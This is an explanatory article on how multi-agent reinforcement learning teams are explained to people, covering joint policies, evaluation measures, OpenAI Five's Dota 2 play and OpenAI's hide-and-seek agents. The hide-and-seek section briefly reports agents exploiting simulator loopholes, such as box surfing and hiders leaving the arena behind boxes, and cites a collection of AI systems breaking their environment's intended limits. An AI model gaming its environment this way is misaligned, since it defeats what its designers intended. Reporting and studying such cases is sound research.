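# Explaining Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning to Human Observers

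## Agent teams and what it means to explain one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train teams for video games, warehouse fleets and simulated rescue missions. The agents learn their tactics in training rather than from a programmer, and those tactics are stored as numbers inside neural networks. A person who wants to know what the team will do next therefore has to watch it or get a simpler description of its behavior, which researchers call an explanation. An explanation must be true of the trained behavior and usable by a human observer, and much of the difficulty is that a description can meet either requirement without the other.

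### From one learner to several

At each step, a single learning agent takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it collects over a run. The result is a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s. Many methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same expectation when it takes action a first. The designer chooses the reward but the policy comes from training, so knowing the reward ("one point per rescued victim") leaves much about the agent's behavior unknown.

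With several agents, what happens next depends on what all of them do, so the natural unit is the joint action, one action for each agent, taken in a joint state. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a joint policy as a function that takes a joint state and returns a probability for every joint action. The number of joint actions grows rapidly with the size of the team. One question in their user study lists five things a rescue robot might do: wait, move, rescue a victim, fight a fire or remove an obstacle. With five actions each, three robots have 125 joint actions and nine have about two million. Nineteen robots, the largest warehouse team in the paper, would have about 19 trillion. The number of joint states also grows. On a six-by-six map, one robot can stand in 36 places and three robots can stand in 46,656 combinations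 of places, not counting fires and victims. To deal with this growth, the paper uses a policy abstraction, a small model of the team built from sampled runs.

Besides their size, teams are hard to explain because their agents often cannot see the whole state. In the rescue simulations from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), a robot observes one grid cell in each direction. A human looking at the full map may think a robot ignored a victim two cells away when the victim was outside its view.

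Each agent also has to learn while its teammates' behavior is changing. Suppose a ground robot learns to wait beside a victim because a drone usually comes to help. If the drone's policy then changes during training and the drone stops coming, the ground robot no longer earns a reward for waiting, even though the map and the victim are the same.

### One controller or many

How bad these problems are depends on who has access to what during training and afterwards. For example, a team might consist of a drone and two ground robots in a damaged building, where rescuing a victim requires the drone and one ground robot to work together.

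Under centralized training and centralized execution, a single policy receives the observations of all three robots and chooses an action for each one at every step. This arrangement makes a joint policy easiest to define, but it requires a working link to every robot at all times.

Under centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning algorithm can use the full map and all three robots' records during training in the simulator. Each robot then follows its own policy, which uses only what that robot observes. The drone must therefore decide whether to hover by the victim without knowing for certain that a ground robot is on its way. Many such methods use value factorization, which expresses the team's expected reward as a function of one learned value per agent.

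Under decentralized training and execution, each robot learns separately and treats the other two as part of the environment, like the walls and fires. Teammates' changing behavior disrupts learning most in this setup. When Boggess and colleagues trained teams this way, they had convergence problems in larger environments and reported results only for smaller ones, with at most five agents, compared with nine for centralized training. They do not say that teammates' changing behavior caused these problems, though one would expect it to.

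Decentralized execution also makes the robots' logs harder to interpret afterwards. The robots share no clock, so each log shows only the order of that robot's own tasks. If the drone put out a fire and a ground robot cleared an obstacle, the logs may not show which happened first.

### What an explanation can cover, and when it arrives

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behavior, or a single action. The older terms are global, for an explanation of the whole policy, and local, for an explanation of one choice. For example, "The drone and a ground robot usually rescue the victim before anyone touches the fire" is a global explanation, and "The drone waited here because no ground robot was close enough to help" is a local one. An operator planning a shift wants a global explanation,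 while an engineer investigating an accident probably wants a local one.

In the 2018 study *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, 82 participants compared pairs of sample explanations of a single agent and tended to prefer those about strategy over those about the next action. The study did not test whether the preferred explanations left participants better informed.

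Some policies are readable by design because they choose actions using a short list of rules, an equation or a decision tree. For other policies, researchers add post-hoc explanations after training, for instance by training a simpler model to copy the neural network (distillation). Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that learn a readable copy.

A policy that is readable by design serves as its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the behavior, whereas a copy may differ from the original policy. For teams, though, readability by design helps less than it seems to. If three robots each run a short decision tree, each tree is easy to follow, but an observer still has to work out what happens when all three run at once on different partial views.

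Some recent work makes part of the network itself readable. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) have each agent compress its past observations and actions into a handful of concepts, then weigh single concepts and pairs of concepts to choose an action. They report competitive performance and say the weights make the agents' reasoning explicit. Seeing the weights may not be enough for a person to predict what the team will do.

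### Four ways to judge an explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the trained policy does. Researchers can measure it without human participants by running the policy and its readable copy on the same situations and counting how often they agree. According to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025), the field overwhelmingly prefers measures of fidelity and performance to tests with people. But fidelity alone is not enough, since a printout of the network's weights would score perfectly and explain nothing. Fidelity to each agent can also overstate fidelity to the team. If a copy matches each of three robots 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it matches their joint action only about 73% of the time.

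A comprehension question is one that a reader can answer from the explanation's text. In the 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues showed participants a map and a sentence explaining that robot III rescues victim A when it detects the victim and robot I or robot II does too. They then asked whether, based on the explanation, robot III rescues victim A on that map. A right answer shows that the participant understood the sentence and applied it correctly, but it is little evidence of what they would expect in a case the sentence does not cover. If the researchers score answers against the explanation, a clear but false explanation can produce scores as high as a true one.

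Forward prediction asks people what the agents will do in a situation they have not been shown. In the single-agent version that Gyevnar and Towers describe, a person is given a policy π, a state s and an explanation, and is asked to name the action π(s). They note that such questions are easy to score but may also be easy to guess, and that one correct next action reveals little about behavior over hundreds of steps, so they also propose asking for the agent's overall goal. Guessing is less of a problem for teams. If each robot has five possible actions, a random guess is right 20% of the time for one robot and 0.8% of the time for the joint action of three.

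Goodness ratings are participants' own opinions, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the wording comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which presents two instruments. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items on whether the explanation helps the reader understand the system, is satisfying, detailed, complete and actionable, and conveys how reliable and trustworthy the system is. It is meant for independent researchers to judge an explanation before anyone uses it. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight similar items with five-point answers, for users who have already worked with the system.

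The robot studies mix the two. The seven statements in the 2022 questionnaire follow the checklist almost item for item, but the study's participants rate them on a five-point scale. Some statements also changed meaning. "Actionable" refers to knowing how to use the tool in the checklist, but to knowing how to answer the questions in the robot study.

Hoffman and colleagues did only limited testing of their satisfaction scale. Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether the draft items belonged, and their answers were consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha = 0.86). But only eight volunteers took part in the check on whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately poor ones 30.00, a large difference that did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. I think this is weak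 support for a scale that so many later studies draw on.

The same explanation can score well on some of these four measures and poorly on others. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using one of four kinds of explanation. One was a sentence stating the agent's next action, which is about as faithful as a description of a single action can be. Participants rated it 3.50 out of 5 for helping them understand the goal, but they picked the right goal 28.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A video of the agent in a similar situation was rated almost the same, at 3.56, but participants who saw it were right 53.0% of the time. With the one-sentence explanation, people who called themselves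 "very confident" were right in 20.8% of cases.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found a similar split outside reinforcement learning. Their 189 participants practiced choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits, with useful explanations, with empty ones that added no new information, or with none. People found the useful and the empty explanations equally satisfying, but those with useful explanations made smaller errors on a later test than those with empty ones. (Their lead in test error over the group with no explanations was not statistically significant.)

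### Why explaining each agent separately falls short

Applying single-agent tools to each member of a team and setting the results side by side can fail to explain the team, as an invented example shows. A drone and a ground robot are near a fire and a victim. Either machine can fight the fire alone, but rescuing the victim takes both. Each cell of the table gives the probability of one joint action.

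| | Ground robot fights fire | Ground robot rescues victim | Ground robot waits | Ground robot moves | Drone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone fights fire | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.35** |
| Drone rescues victim | 0 | **0.30** | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Drone waits | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Drone moves | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Ground robot's total | **0.35** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

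Considered separately, the drone is most likely to fight the fire, at 35%, and so is the ground robot. An observer who reads these two correct statements together will expect both machines at the fire, which never happens. The most likely joint action is the rescue, at 30%, which is in neither statement. Multiplying the separate probabilities is also misleading, because it gives about 12% for both machines fighting the fire and 9% for the rescue.

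Boggess and colleagues make the same point about the side-by-side charts they used as a baseline, where each agent's most likely task sequence "may not reflect the most likely joint behavior". In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess (2025) also warns that carelessly combining the agents' separate information can produce behaviors that do not exist.

The example depends on the two robots' actions being correlated. A central controller can correlate them directly by drawing both actions as a pair. Decentralized robots that draw their actions independently cannot produce this correlation while what each has seen and remembered stays fixed. The probability of any pair is then the product of the two individual probabilities, so the most likely pair combines each robot's most likely action. But a summary pools many runs (100 in the baseline charts), and across runs the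 robots' actions are correlated again because both respond to the same fires and victims.

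## OpenAI Five and the people who watched it

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. Between June 2018 and April 2019 it went from beating amateurs to beating the reigning world champions. Professional players, commentators and OpenAI's own engineers watched the games and tried to explain the team's play. The players and commentators mostly relied on what they saw on the screen. The engineers also trained small extra networks on the team's internal state to display its estimated chance of winning and the buildings it would probably attack next.

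### The team and its results

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three lanes lined with defensive towers connect the bases. Heroes earn gold to buy items. A hero that dies returns after a delay. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a team of five copies of one network, which had about 159 million parameters. Each copy controlled one hero. They learned by self-play, with 80% of games against the current version of the team and 20% against older versions. All five received nearly the same observations, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. An observer therefore rarely had to wonder, as with the rescue robots, whether one agent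 had missed something its teammate saw.

The networks earned rewards for winning and for smaller things such as gaining gold and destroying towers. A setting called team spirit (τ) controlled how much of these rewards the heroes shared. Each hero received (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄, where ρᵢ is its own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. OpenAI raised τ to 1 during training, at which point all five heroes received the same reward. Hand-written rules handled some jobs, including buying items and steering the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. The final team could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

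These were the main matches:

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Five commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
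| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |
| April 18–21, 2019 | 3,193 teams from the public (the "Arena") | 7,215 | 42 |

OG were the reigning world champions, but the blogger Irpan pointed out that they were 11th in one world ranking by the time of the match. He didn't think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams.

### Strange play and the reasons people gave

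The humans who lost to OpenAI Five in August 2018 mostly talked about its aggression. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Merlini recalled that the bots attacked him deep in his own territory as soon as the first units met, which "doesn't happen so often in normal play". His teammate Fogged said that human teams stop to ask whether they are the stronger side, whereas the bots attacked at once. The players attributed the early attacks to a lack of hesitation, but this is closer to a description than an explanation, because the attacks are also the only evidence that the bots did not hesitate.

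OpenAI's engineers gave a more specific explanation in *The International 2018* (2018). In the August 5 games each hero had its own invulnerable courier, where normal Dota gives the whole team one courier that can die. The extra couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes never had to retreat. The couriers were probably only part of the reason for the team's aggression, because some of it seems to have remained after OpenAI switched to a single courier in mid-August and kept training. Berner and colleagues write that the later team still relied heavily on group battles and judged well when an attack by a badly hurt hero was worth the risk, where humans tend to be cautious. The comparison is loose, though, because eight months of training separate the two teams and the paper has no count of early attacks before and after the change.

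The other oddity was that OpenAI Five used buybacks early against OG. A buyback lets a player whose hero has died pay gold to revive it immediately, and human teams rarely use one early in a game. Player.One reported an explanation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that AI generally favors short-term gains while human teams plan for the long term. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI trained the team. By the end of training the reward horizon was 840 seconds, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted for about 37% of an immediate one. Irpan left open whether early buybacks were a good idea that professionals had overlooked or the bot was "just playing weird".

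OpenAI could have settled this by copying a game at the moment a hero died, playing it out many times with and without the buyback, and comparing the results. Berner and colleagues report no such experiment. They say that the final team used resources and abilities that recharge slowly more readily than humans, who save them for a better opportunity. Early buybacks may just be an example of that habit.

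Spectators also couldn't tell which of the team's behaviors were learned and which were scripted. Until December 14, 2018, a hand-written rule decided when to buy back, so anyone explaining a buyback in the August games was explaining that rule. MoonMeander, another of the August players, told PC Gamer about a courier that reached a hero at the exact moment it needed a healing item, which the hero used instantly. He said no human could have done it. But hand-written rules steered the courier, so at most the network had learned to use the item instantly.

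Some explanations had better support because they started from a known fact about the network. Announcing the team in June, OpenAI (2018) described heroes that walked out of areas where projectiles were raining down but did not avoid walking into them. The network's list of inputs included the hero's health but not these areas, so the network could react only once the damage had started.

In two other cases the engineers acted on their explanation, which is at least a partial test:

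- **Badly placed wards.** Wards are items that reveal part of the map. The engineers noticed that heroes dropped them in the direction they were walking, and guessed that the part of the network that chose locations for both jobs was mostly serving movement. They split it in two. They don't report whether the wards improved, and PC Gamer's writer still found them awkwardly placed on August 5.
- **Five heroes in one lane.** At one stage the heroes stuck together in a single lane and fought anyone who came. The engineers thought the team was stuck on a tactic that paid well at first but gave up the resources of the other lanes. They began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving. When they later trained with and without this rule, it made little difference, so the remedy may never have been necessary.

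The commentator Blitz said OpenAI Five felt like "five selfless players". That fits the team-spirit setting, but the only experiment on the setting measured how fast the team learned, not how often heroes sacrificed themselves. It is also unclear why a bot died trying to help the commentator Sheever, its teammate in an April 2019 match where humans and bots shared a side. OpenAI (2019) quotes her as saying "he believed in me", but the bot had trained only alongside copies of itself and may have been doing what it would have done for one of them.

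### The win-probability display

In late June 2018 OpenAI gave the network an extra output that estimated the team's chance of winning. Berner and colleagues describe a small network that takes the main network's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers that serves as its memory of the game so far, and turns it into one probability. The training target is 1 if the team wins and 0 if it loses.

Training used slices of about 30 seconds, and only the last slice of a game contains the result, so the label for every other slice was the network's own estimate at the end of that slice. If a game ends in a win, the last slice trains the network to predict 1 for that kind of position. In later games, slices that end in such a position get a label near 1, and knowledge of the result gradually spreads to earlier parts of the game. The paper reports that this gave the predictions "a degree of calibration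 and accuracy" but gives no figures.

OpenAI then also used the output for the draft, in which the two teams take turns choosing heroes before a game. Games differ at the start almost only in which heroes each team has, so the estimate on the first frame is in effect a rating of the draft. The engineers computed it for all 11 million possible match-ups of the 18 heroes then available, and wrote a search program that used the ratings to choose OpenAI Five's heroes.

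According to OpenAI (2018), after the draft for the first game on August 5, 2018, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%, while human observers thought the match-up was about even. OpenAI Five posted its estimate in the game's public chat, as VentureBeat reported, and won in under 22 minutes. After the second draft it estimated its chance at 76.2% and won again. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for OpenAI Five, which estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost to the humans.

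Three games are weak evidence that the network understood the draft better than the people did. If all three estimates were exactly right, these results had a 70% chance of occurring, compared with 12.5% if every game had been a coin toss. For the first game, the one people disagreed about, a win is less than twice as likely under the 95% estimate as under an even match-up.

The 95% was an estimate of how often one copy of OpenAI Five would beat another from that draft, because the network learned from games in which OpenAI Five played both sides. The observers were presumably judging how humans would play those heroes, so they and the network could both have been right. For example, the drafting program rated a hero called Earthshaker lower than human players do. OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of the hero's "Fissure", a spell that throws up a wall, and so did badly with the hero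 in training. In August, the human players trapped one of OpenAI Five's heroes behind a Fissure, and PC Gamer's writer watched it stand there until it died. A surprising estimate may therefore reflect OpenAI Five's weaknesses more than the quality of the draft.

The win probability display was easier to follow during a game. In the first game against OG, the probability dropped at about five minutes, when OpenAI Five quickly lost three heroes, and reached 95% after about 18 minutes, when it killed three of OG's. But a win probability only evaluates the position and doesn't show viewers where the five heroes will go next.

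### Reading plans from the network

Berner and colleagues asked whether OpenAI Five's heroes, when they hit a tower, had planned to attack it or were just dealing as much damage as they could in the next few seconds. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tried to find out by training an additional kind of output, which they call hidden state decoders. Other researchers usually call these probes, which are small networks trained to extract a fact from the internal state of a larger one.

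Each decoder predicts one kind of event, such as this hero helping to destroy a particular tower. In the training data, the label is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by γ = 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. At 7.5 steps per second, the label is about 0.78 half a minute before the tower falls, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. When the event lies beyond the end of a slice, training uses the decoder's own estimate at the boundary instead, as with the win probability. Training these decoders did not change the main network.

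The readings are easy to misread because they combine how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. A reading of 0.3 could mean an even chance that the tower falls in one minute, or near-certainty that it falls in about two and a half minutes.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They plot recall (the share of real events that a decoder predicted) and the F1 score (which also penalizes false alarms) over the course of training, but do not give the values in the text. Predictions of the team's own attacks were best about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until version 56,000. They conclude that the team planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

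In the first game against OG, the decoders showed an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. One hero's decoder forecast its death, but the hero narrowly escaped. In the second game, the forecast of an attack on a tower vanished when an enemy hero came to defend it.

In that last case, the team may have had a plan and given it up, or the decoder may have been forecasting what would happen and changed its forecast when the situation changed. The decoder's outputs alone can't show which. The same internal state that yielded "we will attack this tower" also yielded "the enemy will destroy our tower" and "this hero will die", which are not the hero's plans. The internal state has to contain a lot of information about the game, and a decoder can extract some that never affects the hero's choice of action.

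One useful experiment would be to train a decoder on ordinary game data, such as each hero's position and heading, and see whether it forecasts attacks as well as the decoder that reads the internal state. If it does, the internal state may hold information only about the current situation. The paper compares the internal state only with earlier versions of itself. A second experiment would be to alter only the internal state so that the decoder predicts a different target, and see whether the hero goes somewhere else. Neither paper reports doing this.

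One of the predictions did affect play. A decoder estimated where each hero would rank in wealth among its teammates at the end of the game, and the hand-written shopping rules used this estimate to decide who should buy shared items such as wards.

### The Arena games that humans won

OpenAI opened the Arena to find out whether people could reliably beat OpenAI Five. The headline win rate of 99.4% counts abandoned games as wins, and players abandoned 3,140 games, some of them right after the draft. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

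Most of the teams that beat OpenAI Five did so only once, though a team that understood it should have been able to beat it again. Berner and colleagues count 29 teams that shared the 42 wins, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits ten wins to a single team. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget also reports that three other teams won three in a row, which doesn't fit the count of 29, perhaps because the two sources count teams differently. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. Some wins probably came down to skill. ONE Esports reported that the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, though that win drew allegations of cheating.

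Luck is unlikely to explain the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times. ONE Esports says the team used one strategy throughout, split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. This makes sense because the bots relied on group battles, and Berner and colleagues recall that early versions fell far behind when opponents avoided fights. The players had found a real regularity in the bots' behavior, but to exploit it they only needed to know that OpenAI Five handled split-pushing badly. They could have won all ten games without being able to predict which hero would defend which tower.

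Most teams never had the chance to learn even that much, since the 3,193 teams played only 7,257 games, a little over two each on average. After losing in April, OG's N0tail said his team would surely win at least one game in five and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He thought the bots handled vision in ways that players could exploit. The August players had similarly noticed that they often got away by turning invisible. The ten-win streak makes N0tail's claim more believable, but OpenAI retired the bots from competition and OG never got to play 50 games.

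The Arena recorded who won, so its results can't show what the winners expected. A forward prediction test could have measured this. OpenAI could have paused recordings of its games, asked players where each hero would be a minute later, and compared the answers of teams that had won with those of teams that had only lost. It could also have shown half of the players the decoders' forecasts.

Some players reported learning from the bots. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that dozens of professionals had practiced against its earlier one-on-one bot, and Blitz said that everyone had since adapted to its fast style. This suggests that players learned to keep up with a single opponent, which is easier than predicting five. In April 2019 OpenAI's testers said they had learned from playing alongside the full team, and the public later played 35,466 cooperative games with it. In the mixed match with Sheever,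 the bots' human teammates could see parts of the decoders' forecasts. Raiman and colleagues hoped that displays like this would help people and agents work together, but did not measure whether the forecasts helped those players coordinate.

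## Hide-and-seek agents and the strategies researchers named

In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, using the same system that had trained its Dota 2 team. The game was much smaller than Dota 2 and had so few objects that the researchers could measure what the agents did with them as well as watch. They divided the training into six stages and named each one after what the agents were doing, such as "fort building". These names describe the agents' play in that game well, but they are a weaker guide to what the agents can do in other tasks or what agents trained under slightly different rules will do.

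### The game and its reward

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent acts on its own view, a 135-degree cone in front of it, although the training algorithm uses the full state. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena.

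After that, each hider gets +1 on each step that all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. An agent loses 10 points for leaving the play area and gets no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learn by self-play, so both sides improve together and one side's gain is the other's loss. If the hiders learn to shut themselves in, the seekers lose most games. Any seeker that happens to get over the wall then collects reward it would otherwise have missed, so training makes that behavior more common. The hiders then start losing inside their forts, and training favors any hider behavior that keeps the seekers out. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum because the agents keep setting each other new tasks.

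### The six stages

| Stage | What the agents do | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide behind them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
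| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock the spare boxes too before they build | Later |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say ramp defense appeared after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, instead of 110 million.

The counts also depend heavily on how the agents learn. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) reports strategies emerging much earlier with about one-twentieth of OpenAI's batch size (the amount of experience behind each update to the network), although a quarter of the usual batch size was too small in OpenAI's runs. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two teams may have counted batches differently. In *AgentGarten* (2026), the players are pretrained foundation models that,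 after each round, write down what they learned for later agents to read. They began using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games. These models presumably already knew what a ramp was for, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover it by chance.

Baker and colleagues thought ramp defense would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts but did not expect box surfing. Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move itself whether or not it is standing on the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it, even when the agent is on top. The agents found other loopholes too. For example, some hiders left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behavior by AI systems, and one of its categories is systems that break the intended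 limits of their training environment.

Surfing is hard to explain in terms of the team alone because it depends on a simulator rule that lets agents drag a box while standing on it. An observer who knew the agents well but assumed this couldn't be done would have called the move impossible.

### How the researchers identified the stages

People named the strategies after watching games, and the researchers then looked for signs of each one in a few statistics. For both the preparation phase and the main phase, they recorded the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many objects were locked at the end. When the hiders began building forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. When the seekers began using ramps, ramps moved more in the main phase. When the hiders began using surf defense, they locked more boxes by the end of preparation.

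Box surfing, one of the six strategies, caused only a "slight increase" in box movement during the main phase, which isn't enough to show that seekers were riding on boxes. The researchers acknowledge that total movement does not show direction, and that good statistics will become harder to design as environments grow. The reward doesn't reveal the stages either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defense, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box.

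This method would miss some kinds of behavior because it measures only objects. A change in how two seekers split up to search would barely affect the statistics, so someone would have to notice it on video. In a simpler version of the arena, one hider dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate while the teammate was bringing in the ramp. The researchers found this by looking at individual games, and a count of locked boxes would not have shown it.

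The statistics can also make a team look more coordinated than it is. Baker and colleagues write that the hiders learn an efficient division of labor. Their evidence is that teams of two and three lock 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a single hider. But three hiders that ignored each other and each locked the nearest box would also lock more boxes than one. The recordings of hiders each fetching their own box are better evidence, though Baker and colleagues do not report how many games look like that.

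The arms-race story is also partly an interpretation. Hiders began defending against ramps soon after seekers began using them, which suggests that the hiders were responding to the seekers' ramp use. The researchers could have tested this by training hiders against seekers that never learn to use ramps and checking whether the hiders still locked the ramps away, but they don't report doing so.

### Testing for general skills

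The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned skills that were useful outside hide-and-seek. They built five single-agent tests and continued training the hide-and-seek agents on each one. For comparison, they trained some agents from scratch and others that had first been rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely visited ("exploration agents" below).

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
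|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a hidden box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Object Counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the exploration agents |
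| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents trained from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

An observer who had watched these agents build forts would expect them to do best on Shelter Construction (last row), but their hundreds of millions of games gave them no advantage there.

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents taken from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last were 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tests, agents from all stages did about equally well, even those from the running-and-chasing stage, which had never built anything. The researchers suggest that the agents' skills are entangled, so that training on a new task cannot easily separate out one skill and reuse it. OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that the agents clearly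 could build shelters but needed a lot more training to use that skill in other contexts.

The tests are a somewhat harsh way of checking this because the researchers reset the final layer of each network before the new training began, so the agents lost part of what turned their internal state into actions. The results therefore show how quickly agents relearn, not what they would do if simply moved to a new arena. Every test used a single agent, so none checked whether teamwork carried over.

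### Why "they build shelters" predicts so little

"The hiders build shelters" is a true statement about hiders trained in the standard arena. Baker and colleagues also trained new agents in altered versions of the game, and small changes were enough to make it false:

- **No walls.** With one agent per side and no walls in the arena, only two stages appeared. In most of these runs the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. With walls, one agent per side still went through all six stages.
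- **Food that moves.** In one variant the hiders could also earn reward by eating food that kept reappearing somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort big enough to enclose the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.
- **Food to protect.** In another variant the seekers earned reward only by collecting food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while they were still immobile and boxed them in.

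These were different agents, and a description of one team need not apply to another. But people generalize from such descriptions when they conclude that hide-and-seek teaches agents to build shelters. The food games also show that knowing the reward was not enough to predict what the hiders would do, since the researchers had written the rules themselves and still guessed wrong.

The evidence for the original agents is weaker. When Baker and colleagues moved these agents, without further training, to games with four to six hiders or with extra ramps or boxes, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This suggests the agents still coped, but the researchers measured reward and did not report whether the hiders built forts the same way.

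A more useful description would state when a strategy occurs, for example that hiders lock boxes around themselves if they have enough time before the seekers move and enough boxes within reach. Researchers could then test the description by shortening the preparation phase and asking people to predict what the hiders will do.

### Finding the stages automatically

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, tried to group team behavior without anyone choosing statistics in advance. Their method, MOHBA, needs only recordings of states and actions, with no access to the agents' networks or rewards. It squeezes each recording into a short list of numbers for the whole group, the joint code z, and another for each agent i, the individual code zᵢ. A network then tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's code. Summed over agents and steps,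 training maximizes

log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β × (distance of each zᵢ from what z predicts + distance of z from a standard pattern)

where the distances are between probability distributions and β sets how much they count. The first part makes the codes informative. The first distance ties each agent's code to the group's, and the second encourages the joint codes to fall into clumps, which the researchers read as kinds of team behavior.

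The researchers tested the method on two simple movement games, on simulated bodies whose limbs were controlled by separate agents, and on hide-and-seek. One of the simple games shows why the joint code matters. Two agents each learned to go to region A or region B, which allows four combinations, but the pair received no reward if both went to B. The method found three joint clusters, one for each rewarded combination.

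For hide-and-seek, Omidshafiei and colleagues used agents that OpenAI had released from four of the six stages, leaving out the two surfing stages. They mixed 100 recordings from each stage, and the clusters "correspond well" to OpenAI's stage names. Ramp defense came out closer to fort building than to ramp use, perhaps because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders in both ramp defense and fort building.

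This is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The researchers compared the clusters with the names on a plot but did not score how well they matched. They also named each recording according to the version of the agents that produced it, so a game in which the fort builders failed to build a fort still counted as "fort building". The method may have separated the four versions of the network by any difference in how they moved, not necessarily by strategy. A harder test would have used recordings from all through training and checked whether the boundaries between clusters fell where OpenAI had put the boundaries between strategies.

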